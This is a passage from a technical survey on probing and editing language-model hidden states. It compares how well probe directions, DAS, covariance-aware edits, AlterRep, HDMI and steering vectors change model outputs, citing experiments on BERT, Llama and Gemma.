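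To remedy this, they trained the probe with dropout, which sets a random selection of its inputs to zero at each training step. A probe that relies on one copy fails whenever dropout removes that copy, so it does better to use both. Suppose a hidden state is (y, y), where y is 1 or −1, and a linear probe must predict y while dropout removes each entry half the time. If the probe uses only one entry, its average squared error is at best 0.50. If it weighs both equally, it can reach 0.33. The shortest edit that flips the first probe's prediction for the state (1, 1) produces (−1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on which entry the probe uses. The shortest edit that flips the second probe's prediction produces (−1, −1). Only the second edit is certain to change the entry that the model uses.

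Tucker, Eisape and colleagues switched dropout off during the search itself. They also replaced the patience rule with a target for the probe's error, which let them vary the strength of the edit. Stronger edits and higher dropout rates usually changed the output more.

With dropout, the depth probe changed the missing-word model's predictions, so its earlier failure was not evidence that BERT makes no use of depth. Dropout also increased the effect on the question-answering model. In sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", edits at layer 2 with ordinary distance probes made at most a 2% difference between the two readings. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the difference was about 20%. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at predicting trees, which is another reason not to choose a probe for editing by its accuracy alone.

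Dropout does not explain the whole reversal. The 2022 experiments also used a smaller question-answering model, trained the probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of the first study's 30, and added the sentences about tall men and women, which showed the largest effects. Even without dropout, the distance probe had a small effect in these experiments, and that effect shrank when training stopped at 30 passes. Still, in the new experiments on this model, the depth probes without dropout had smaller effects than those with any amount of it.

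They also used the search to correct errors. The question "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?" has one right answer, because the plural "were" agrees only with "keys". On 288 questions of this kind, editing layer 4 towards the correct tree improved the model's answers, and probes with dropout usually improved them more. The highest dropout rates did worse when the search pushed the probe's error very low, perhaps because the edited states had become unlike any that BERT produces.

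For two models that predict whether one sentence follows from another, the predictions never changed by more than 1%, whatever the dropout rate. One of these models still scored 99% on test items designed to catch models that ignore grammar. It was trained on similar items, so it may have learned shortcuts for them, but it may also use a form of sentence structure that even the dropout probes don't detect.

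### Refitting the probe after an edit

Hidden states can hold many more than two copies of a concept. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examined a common test in which researchers delete the component of the hidden state along the probe's direction and use any drop in the model's accuracy to measure how much the model relied on the concept. He trained a new probe on the states after the deletion. In small networks that tracked running quantities, such as whether a string of bits had contained an odd number of ones, the new probe was about as accurate as the old one. In one case, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after it.

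On two of Jiang's three tasks, deleting one direction lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. He then kept deleting directions and retraining until no linear probe did better than chance or he had deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions. Deleting this larger set removed between 78% and 98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting equally many random directions removed under 4%. The networks had therefore depended on the information even when deleting one direction had little effect. In pretrained models with 768-entry hidden states, a linear probe could usually still recover some of the information after 256 deletions, and a nonlinear probe might recover more.

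The closed-form edit changes only the component that this test deletes, so the old value may remain in other directions, where later layers can still use it. Before concluding that a model ignores a concept, researchers can run an easy check based on Jiang's method. They remove the first probe's direction from the training states, fit a second probe to what is left, and apply it to the edited state. If the second probe still gives the old value, the edit has corrected only one copy of the concept's value.

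## When the model does not use the probe's direction: birth years in Llama-2

The X-ray networks and the question-answering version of BERT may not have responded to edits because they did not use the concept, or because the edits missed the part of the hidden state that they do use. Emneby and colleagues chose a case where the model is known to use the concept. They probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, because Heinzerling and Inui had already shown that shifting hidden states along suitable directions changes such numbers in a model's output. If an edit fails here, it moved the hidden state in the wrong direction or not far enough.

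### Swapping one person's birth year for another's

Each of the 8,000 prompts contained a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit is the decade. The expected decade is the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the model's probability for each. Emneby and colleagues fitted linear probes to the true birth years, which were scaled to have a variance of 1.

To test a direction v of length 1, they took two people, say a base person born in the 1920s and a source person born in the 1980s, and gave the base person's hidden state the source person's component along v. This means adding

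(v·z_source − v·z_base) v

to the base state. If the model uses v for birth years, the expected decade should move from about 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared gap between the expected decade after the edit and the source person's true decade.

Emneby and colleagues compared three kinds of direction. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the probe weights with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ‖w‖², that discourages large weights. They fitted ridge probes for about a dozen values of λ and kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction on the outcomes of the swaps rather than to predict birth years.

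| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Intervention loss | Variance of hidden states along it | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The OLS probe explains about 93% of the variation in birth years, but a swap along its direction leaves the loss at 13.7, the same as with no edit. The DAS direction works best for editing, although it explains only 31% of the variation. The root-mean-square error between the output's decade and the source's is 3.7 decades without an edit, 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS.

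Even the best edit therefore succeeds only partly. Some of the remaining error may be unrelated to the direction, since the model may not have learned the source person's birth year. Copying the source's entire vector would have shown how much error is unavoidable, but the paper doesn't report that test.

The OLS probe's low reading error is also misleading, because it was measured on the examples used to fit the probe. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the names, the OLS error rose from 0.05 on the training names to 0.38 on the new ones, while the ridge error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. For 4,096 weights and 6,400 training examples, a textbook formula for normally distributed data predicts a similar jump, to about 7.7 times the training error.

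### Why least squares favours quiet directions

To see where the OLS weights go, one can describe the hidden states by their principal directions, a set of perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The regression then splits into a separate problem for each direction. If zⱼ is example j's coordinate along one of them and fⱼ is its birth year, both measured from their averages, the weight w on that direction minimises

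Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the slope to zero and dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n),

where the covariance is between the coordinate and the birth year. With λ = 0, this is the OLS weight.

Dividing by the variance can produce large weights along quiet directions, where the hidden states hardly vary. Even if a coordinate is unrelated to birth year, its covariance with birth year in a sample of n examples is rarely exactly zero. If the coordinate has standard deviation σ and the birth years have a variance of 1, this covariance is typically about σ/√n. OLS divides it by σ², so the weight is about 1/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

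Suppose a useful direction has variance 4 and covariance 1 with birth year, and a useless one has a standard deviation of 0.01. With 8,000 examples, the useless direction's covariance with birth year is typically about 0.00011. OLS then gives the useful direction a weight of 0.25 and the useless one a weight of 1.12. The useless direction changes the predictions by only about 0.01, but a closed-form edit would move 4.5 times as far along it as along the useful one. The best ridge probe for birth years had λ = 10,000, so λ/n was 1.25. That penalty reduces the useful direction's weight to 0.19 and the useless direction's to 0.00009.

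The measurements fit this account. Emneby and colleagues calculated the covariance with birth year along each of the 4,096 principal directions, and for 3,976 of them it was within three standard errors of zero. They also used DAS to search combinations of the 100 directions with the largest OLS weights, in case directions that do nothing individually had an effect together. The search found no combination that changed the output.

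Swaps along the OLS direction are small, since two people's states typically differ by about 0.2 along it, against 2.8 along the ridge direction. But a larger edit would have to be enormous to move a state much along the DAS direction, because the OLS and DAS directions are almost perpendicular. Moving a state by one standard deviation along the DAS direction would take an edit of length 31 along the OLS direction, or about 215 standard deviations along the OLS direction.

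### The same failure without sampling noise

The second experiment used a small transformer trained on a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Emneby and colleagues could calculate the belief state exactly for all 9,840 sequences of up to eight symbols, so their data had no sampling noise.

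The OLS probe read the beliefs with a squared error of 0.0001, about 40 times lower than the best ridge probe's. They then edited the states towards chosen beliefs, using a version of the closed-form edit that sets several scores at once. With the OLS probe, the edits had almost no effect on the output, and the intervention loss (here the squared error in the next-symbol probabilities) was 0.214. The loss was 0.0020 with ridge and 0.0019 with DAS.

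Testing the probe on new data would not have revealed the problem. On held-out sequences, the OLS probe still predicted the beliefs about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its edits had no effect. A single direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 91.5% of the OLS probe's total squared weight. Some low-variance directions evidently have a small but repeatable correlation with the beliefs that the later layers do not use.

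The theory covers only regression probes for numerical concepts, whereas most probes classify. But Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a similar separation for classification probes. They expressed Gemma-2-2B's computations as sparse features and traced which features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any predicted tokens. Removing those that contributed only to the token changed every prediction and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed 25% of predicted tokens. This evidence is weaker than that from the birth-year swaps, because the next word after a toxic quotation need not depend on whether the quotation is toxic.

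### Training a direction on the outcomes of edits

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to test whether a network carries out a known algorithm. Its smallest example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should answer "yes" only if both are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20° to get a hidden state (h₁, h₂), and answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8.

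The inputs (0, 1) give the state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) give (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from the second run into the first gives a sum of only 1.54, so the answer stays "no". The copy was meant to act like changing the first input to 1, which would make the answer "yes". If we first rotate both states back by 20°, the first coordinate equals the first input, and copying it gives the right answer.

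DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent. For many pairs of inputs, it rotates both hidden states, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to what the known algorithm would give. For birth years, Emneby and colleagues trained a single direction to bring the expected decade close to the source person's. The user normally has to choose how many coordinates to swap, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes an extension that learns this number.

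DAS minimises intervention loss, so a low loss is unsurprising. With enough dimensions to search, DAS can even exploit accidental structure. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights, its swaps began to produce the intended outputs once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. In the birth-year experiment, the agreement with ridge regression is better evidence. The ridge probes were fitted without any edits, and edits were used only to choose λ. The chosen probe was only 26° from the DAS direction, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

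DAS also requires knowing the right output for every swap and backpropagating through the later layers. A less demanding remedy uses only the probe and the hidden states.

### Measuring distance by the spread of the data

The closed-form edit is the shortest one in Euclidean distance, which treats a step of length 1 as equally large in every direction. But that step is ten standard deviations in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it takes the state far outside the data. The squared distance δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the edit and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, corrects for this by measuring steps in standard deviations.

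To find the shortest edit under this distance, minimise δᵀΣ⁻¹δ subject to w·δ = t − s. At the minimum, Σ⁻¹δ must be a multiple of w, so δ is a multiple of Σw. The constraint fixes the multiple:

δ = (t − s) Σw / (wᵀΣw).

In this example, Σ = diag(4, 0.01), so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.1. The probe has w = (0.5, 2), and its score should rise by 2. The table compares the two edits.

| Distance | Edit | Standard deviations on the loud axis | Standard deviations on the quiet axis |
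|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.24, 0.94) | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| Covariance-aware | (3.85, 0.04) | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Both edits raise the score by 2. The covariance-aware edit is four times longer in Euclidean distance, but it ends at a state that real inputs could plausibly produce.

Computing the edit doesn't require the full covariance matrix, because Σw contains only the covariance of each entry of z with the probe score, and wᵀΣw is the variance of that score. The edit therefore changes each entry by the amount it typically changes across the data when the score changes by t − s.

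The distinction behind this formula comes from research on brain recordings by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), who call w a filter and Σw, suitably scaled, an activation pattern in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The filter extracts a signal from the measurements, and the pattern describes how that signal appears in them. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. The best filter is (1, −1), which subtracts the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0), because the second electrode records no brain signal. The Euclidean edit that raises the filter's output by 1 is (0.5, −0.5), which raises the brain signal by 1 but also lowers the heartbeat by 0.5.

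A linear discriminant probe assumes that both classes have the same covariance Σ. Its weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average states with and without the concept. Multiplying by Σ gives μ₁ − μ₀, so the covariance-aware edit runs along the difference between the class means. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the pattern is again (1, 0), but the discriminant weights are proportional to (1, 2). The second measurement gets twice the weight of the first only because it helps cancel noise.

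This may explain why Inference-Time Intervention worked better along the difference of means than along the probe normal. However, *Genesis Steering* (2026) shows that the two directions coincide if the direction separating the classes is a principal direction of the data.

### What a covariance-aware edit can get wrong

A covariance-aware edit changes everything that correlates with the probe score, so it can work even when the probe is poorly chosen. In the first section's toy X-ray network, the output depended on z₁ but the probe used only z₂, so the Euclidean edit left the output at 5%. If the two entries have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the covariance-aware edit is (0.8, 1), and the output rises to 35%.

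But the edit would have moved z₁ in the same way if z₁ had encoded the patient's age and age was correlated with edema. In that case, a change in the output would not show that the network uses edema. A covariance-aware edit can therefore make a network seem to use a concept it ignores. A Euclidean edit along a bad probe can cause the opposite error, where the network uses the concept but seems not to.

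Sampling noise also affects Σw. For an OLS probe, Σw is the covariance of each entry with the target, and ridge regression approaches the same direction as λ becomes very large. On birth years, the intervention loss rose again when λ was too large, so the covariance-aware edit of the OLS probe should do worse than the best ridge probe. One likely reason is that the noise in a covariance, about σ/√n, is largest along high-variance directions. The highest-variance direction in Llama's states had a variance of 25,570, so noise alone would typically give it a covariance with birth year of about 1.8. Even a perfect correlation with birth year would give the ridge direction a covariance of only 1.96.

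Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, searched for the best compromise with classification probes. They calculated a family of directions,

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where Σ_W is the average covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. The directions run from a discriminant probe at small λ to the difference of means at large λ. They tested these on truthfulness and sentiment in instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. To prevent a direction from winning merely by disturbing the model more, they compared edits that changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

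In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. For sentiment, however, a direction partway along the family had an effect 27% to 56% stronger than the difference of means. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched, and it varied with the layer and the type of edit. These experiments support using a direction near the difference of means, but the exact choice still needs to be tested on the model's output.

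### Splitting the gap between implied and real effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove an exact formula for how far a linear probe can misestimate an edit's effect. Their probes predict the model's own output, such as the log-probability of an answer, from a weighted sum of the hidden state. A probe's slope implies how much any edit should change the output, and ρ is the average of these implied changes. The actual average change, α, is calculated to first order by multiplying each edit by the gradient of the output at that hidden state.

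Let δ̄ be the average edit, γ the average gradient, and v the covariance-aware edit that changes the probe's reading by the same amount as δ̄. Then

ρ − α = (ρ − v·γ) + (v·γ − δ̄·γ) + (δ̄·γ − α).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds, and each bracket isolates one source of error:

- ρ − v·γ compares the slope fitted across different inputs with the network's average local slope. It is zero if the upper layers are linear or the states are normally distributed.
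- v·γ − δ̄·γ is the omitted-variable term. It measures the effect of everything that normally changes along with the probe's reading but that the edit leaves alone.
- δ̄·γ − α arises when the edit is larger for inputs on which the output is more or less sensitive. It is zero for a fixed shift, but generally not for a shift to a fixed target score, which differs from state to state.

The simplest example is a hidden state that contains the same number twice, (x, x), where the probe reads the first copy but the output depends on the second. Adding 1 to the first copy has an implied effect of 1 and a real effect of 0, and the omitted-variable term accounts for the whole gap. The covariance-aware edit, (1, 1), changes both copies, so its real effect equals its implied effect. In general, choosing δ̄ = v makes the omitted-variable term zero, which is a second justification for the covariance-aware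 edit, although the other two errors can remain.

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in four language models by shifting hidden states along sparse-autoencoder features that a statistical test had linked to the output. The real effect was typically only 3% to 5% of what the probe implied. The first two error terms were each about as large as the implied effect, so correcting only the omitted-variable term would still leave large errors.

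The gradient, which takes one backward pass per input, was far more reliable. When they removed single features and the output changed, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. The probes did so in 17% to 35% of cases, counting a prediction of no change as wrong. But the gradient describes only small edits, and for most features it became inaccurate when the shift reached five times the feature's highest observed activation.

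### When the difference of means fails too

Guo and colleagues also prove that no statistic based only on hidden states and outputs, including a difference of class means, can determine the effect of an edit in a direction along which the observed states never vary. Two networks could behave identically on all the data and still respond differently to that edit. A difference of means computed from the same states avoids this problem because it lies within the directions in which they vary. But it only measures how the average states of the two groups differ, and the later layers may respond to something else.

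Unbalanced examples are a more common problem. If most of the X-rays with edema came from one hospital, the difference of means would include the difference between hospitals. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues produced this failure on purpose in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). They computed directions for ten concepts, first from texts with a natural mix of topics and then from a skewed set in which about 90% of the texts came from one group of topics. With the skewed set, a direction based on means had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score, which combines concept, relevance and fluency, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

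Their remedy, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), needs examples of several other concepts. It finds directions along which the states for the target concept vary more than the states for the other concepts, and keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along those directions. Because the other concepts' states also vary by topic, this removes most of the topic direction. CCS scored 0.543 with the skewed texts, 12% below its score with balanced ones. Removing the topic direction using topic labels scored 0.583.

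For some concepts, the difference of means contains no information. If a concept is present when z₁ and z₂ have the same sign, as in the earlier example of a curved probe, both classes can average (0, 0). The right edit then depends on the starting state, because adding the concept means raising z₂ at (2, −0.5) but lowering it at (−2, 0.5). *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) handles these cases by replacing the fixed shift with gradient steps on a nonlinear score, so the direction of the edit changes with the hidden state.

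## Editing methods compared on the same models and tasks

Most of the experiments so far each tested one method, with its own model and measure of success, so their results cannot show which method is best. A few studies have compared several methods side by side, but they mostly disagree about which one that is, partly because they edit different layers and measure different things.

### AlterRep: crossing several boundaries at once

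*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlterRep, a linear method for concepts that a hidden state stores in several directions. It starts with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction from the hidden states, as Jiang did. This produces perpendicular directions w₁ to wₘ, each of which separates examples with the concept from those without it.

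Let pₖ be the state's position along wₖ, and let r be what remains of the state once all m components are gone. If each direction has length 1, the edited states are

r + α Σ |pₖ| wₖ to make the concept present, and r − α Σ |pₖ| wₖ to make it absent.

With α = 1, a component on the wrong side of its boundary moves to the mirror-image position, and a component on the right side stays where it is. MidSteer's plain reflection would also flip the correct ones. Larger values of α scale up every component's distance from the boundary, so with α = 4, components at −1 and 3 move to 4 and 12, but one at −0.01 only reaches 0.04. Components on the wrong side therefore always cross the boundary, but those that started near it end up barely past it.

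Ravfogel and colleagues tested AlterRep on BERT with sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy." The correct verb is "is", because the blank lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". If an edit makes the blank's hidden state resemble one from inside the clause, BERT should become more likely to predict "are". The probes' training sentences were all in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the directions the probes found were unlikely to contain information about the verb's number. The test is demanding because the edit changes only whether the blank is represented as inside the clause, and the predicted verb's number has to change as a grammatical consequence.

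The experiments used eight directions and α = 4, and edited one layer at a time. In the 12-layer version of BERT, the edit worked as intended only in the middle layers. At layer 7, editing the hidden state to represent the blank as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb by 14 percentage points. Editing it to represent the blank as outside the clause lowered that probability by at most 2 points, from a starting value of only 8%. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, this second edit lowered the probability by up to 16 points. Edits along eight random directions had small effects that didn't fit the grammar. When the two nouns were both singular or both plural, the clause boundary should not matter, and the edits made no significant difference.

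Probes detected the clause boundary accurately at every layer, so their accuracy could not have identified the layers where the edit worked. Ravfogel and colleagues add that a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the later layers are nonlinear and may transform the edited state in unexpected ways.

### Scoring edits with a second probe

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* compared AlterRep with five other methods on BERT, using sentences from Wikipedia such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door." The edit should change the hidden state's information about whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, but not its information about the number of the other noun, "keys". The researchers trained a separate validation probe for each property, on sentences they had not used to train the probes that guide the edits.

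Completeness measures how fully the target property has changed. For a property with two values, it is the average probability that the validation probe assigns to the new value. Selectivity measures how well the other property has been preserved. It is 1 minus the shift in that property's probabilities, with the shift expressed as a fraction of the largest possible shift. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

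Suppose that after an edit, the validation probe assigns 90% probability to a plural subject, so completeness is 0.90. The other probe's probability that the second noun is singular falls from 80% to 60%. This is a drop of 20 points out of a possible 80, so selectivity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Reliability is then 0.82.

The table shows the scores at BERT's last layer, with each method run at the strength where it was most reliable. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are adversarial attacks on a nonlinear probe and are related to the search by Tucker and colleagues. INLP and RLACE are meant to erase the property instead of setting a new value, so they should ideally leave the validation probe split 50–50.

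| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a new value, linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value, one gradient step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets a new value, several attacks combined | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a new value, repeated gradient steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases the property, linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
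| RLACE | Erases the property, linear adversary | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so their results differ because of how they use the classifiers' directions. After INLP removed the directions, the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. The researchers suspect that the problem is the goal of removing the concept. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a real sentence whose hidden state BERT might produce, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The validation probes were not trained on hidden states that lack number, so their predictions for them may mean little.

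The gradient attacks were the most reliable methods at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable at layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM achieved the best score at any layer, at layer 4. BERT may store the subject's number in a more nonlinear form in early layers and in a linear form near the output, where the last step requires linear form. If so, a nonlinear probe at the last layer would add little except more ways to disturb the other property.

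The best-performing strength for AlterRep at the last layer was α = 0.1. Taken literally, this leaves each component at a tenth of its original size, yet the validation probe predicted the new value with near certainty. The classifiers' weight vectors may not have had length 1, which would change the meaning of α. The printed formula doesn't show whether they did, because it multiplies by the hidden state where the original formula multiplies by the direction. Anyone who copies a value of α from a paper into another implementation should check how each scales the weight vectors.

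Completeness is a better check than validity because it's measured with a probe that wasn't used to make the edit. But it's still measured with a probe, so a high score doesn't show that the edit changes the model's output. The researchers measured the effect on BERT's output only for edits at the last layer. Without an edit, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, and at most strengths AlterRep reversed nearly all of these choices. Random damage would have left about half of them correct, so the edit did change the grammatical number. The gradient attacks could reverse as many choices, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity had fallen further.

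More reliable edits generally changed the output more. This was tested at the last layer, where an effect is easiest to get because only the prediction head comes after the edit, and the head almost has to use information about the next word's grammatical number. It is unknown whether the methods that did best at layer 4 would also have changed the output.

### Following the output instead of a probe: HDMI

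*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), which, unlike every method above, needs no trained probe. The user names the word the model was going to produce, such as "is", and the word it should produce instead, such as "are". HDMI then takes gradient steps on the hidden state to raise the margin, which is the new word's output score minus the old word's.

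At the last layer, each word's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state. If u_new and u_old are the two words' weight vectors, the gradient of the margin is always u_new − u_old. The settings in the experiments were 30 steps of size 1, so at this layer the whole procedure amounts to adding

30 (u_new − u_old).

This is the direction of the closed-form edit for a probe with several classes, where the classes are the words in the model's vocabulary. The direction is fixed for each pair of words, so a user could calculate the length that gives a chosen margin instead of searching for it. At earlier layers, the gradient depends on the hidden state, so the search is necessary.

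Subtracting the old word's score matters because a step chosen only to raise the new word's score can raise the old word's score more. For example, if u_new = (1, 0) and u_old = (2, 0), a step of length 1 along u_new adds 1 to the new word's score and 2 to the old word's. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dropping the old word from the objective lowered completeness from 0.94 to 0.74 and left selectivity at 0.81.

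Khorasani and colleagues used the same definitions of completeness and selectivity, and the same kind of agreement sentences, with edits at the last layer.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
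| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

(A table in the appendix gives PGD the same scores on Pythia as on Llama, probably through a copying error.)

HDMI also did best or tied for best on most tasks from CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that each isolate one grammatical contrast, but it was clearly worse than other methods on some. For example, its reliability on a Llama task about linking a question word to a missing subject was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM and 0.95 for PGD.

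The CausalGym scores are less informative than they look, because the property that the edit should leave unchanged is the type of the most recent preposition, and some prompts, such as "John walked because ___", contain no preposition. On the gender task with such prompts, all four methods had a selectivity of 1.00 on both models, so selectivity could not distinguish them. The rival methods also relied on probes that were only about 70% accurate for some tasks on Pythia, until Khorasani and colleagues trained the probes on more data.

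HDMI is sure to raise the chosen word's score relative to the old word's, so the experiment tests whether a probe's reading changes to match. This is the reverse of testing a probe-based edit, which is sure to change the probe's reading but may not change the output. For subject number, the probe's reading usually does change to match HDMI's edit, at least at the last layer, where the hidden state mostly has to encode the next word anyway.

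With HDMI, the user gives up the ability to request a concept value. HDMI could raise the X-ray network's score for "abnormal", but the radiologist wanted to know whether correcting edema would do that, and the network has no edema output for HDMI to raise instead. For the same reason, an HDMI edit cannot test whether a model uses a concept, because the output moves as requested whether the model uses it or not.

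A word that seems to imply a concept value may not determine it. Khorasani and colleagues extended HDMI to edit text, using lookahead gradients that link an earlier token to a later change. When they asked for "was" to become "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", the model wrote "Today, we were upset". "They were" would have satisfied the request equally well. In another example, they changed "his own bag" to "her own bag" in a sentence about a boy. The edited sentence still mentioned a boy, but the next one began with "She".

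### Detecting a concept and steering text: AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on whole paragraphs and on 500 varied concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Grammatical number, by contrast, has two values and shows up in a single word. The paper scored each direction on how well it detected the concept in text and how well it made a model write about the concept.

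For each concept, Wu and colleagues paired 72 texts that contain it, written by a language model, with 72 that don't. Each method derived one direction from these examples, except for sparse autoencoders, whose directions already existed. The detection test included difficult negative examples that use a related word in another sense. To test steering, the researchers added a multiple of the direction to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

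The table gives averages over two layers in each of the two models. The detection score is the AUROC.

| Direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1: trained to detect the concept and to produce it | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
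| Main direction of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Main direction of variation among positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Normal of a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to produce the concept | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The linear probe ranks second of eight at detection, almost level with the difference of means, but seventh at steering. Any answer without a 0 scores at least 1, so an average of 0.098 means that at most one answer in ten had no 0. The rank correlation between the detection and steering columns is 0.29, which is indistinguishable from no relation with only eight directions.

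The two autoencoder rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same dictionary of features. Choosing the feature that best detects the concept, instead of the one whose label matches it, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 and slightly lowered steering. The gap between the probe normal and the difference of means also reflects only their directions, since both vectors had length 1 and were tested over the same range of strengths. This gap agrees with the results for truthfulness and birth years, where accurate probes found directions the model barely used.

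The last row is surprising because that vector's training rewarded exactly what the steering test measures. The rule for setting steering strength may explain the result. It multiplied each vector by a factor and by the largest activation along that vector. The vector in the last row was the only one that did not have length 1, and because a longer vector also gives larger measured activations, the rule counted its length twice.

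Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, well above every direction. Fine-tuning the model with LoRA, which trains a small addition to its weights, scored 0.615. The benchmark favors prompting because instruction-following models have been trained extensively to obey prompts. Still, a user who only wants text about a bridge has little reason to edit hidden states.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the low scores for sparse autoencoders. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that users attach to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, and chose a strength for each feature separately. Features selected this way steered Gemma-2-9B nearly as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting.

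This is only a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that a separate score predicted would steer poorly, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. They therefore measured steering only on the concepts that autoencoders handle best, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed their list of concepts in advance. Someone who needs to correct a particular concept can't switch to one with a better feature. Jørgensen and Hansen also set the feature to a chosen value, while the main results in AxBench come from adding a vector. Still, the new results show that poor labels caused part of the original failure, a possibility Wu and colleagues had raised.

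### Removing directions or keeping only them

An older, smaller comparison shows that the choice of operation can reverse a conclusion. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied versions of BERT and RoBERTa that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In their test set, the two sentences differ by one noun phrase, and the answer depends on only two properties, which are how the phrases are related (every poodle is a dog, for instance) and which direction of inference the context allows. For example, "Some poodle barked" implies "Some dog barked", but "No dog barked" implies "No poodle barked".

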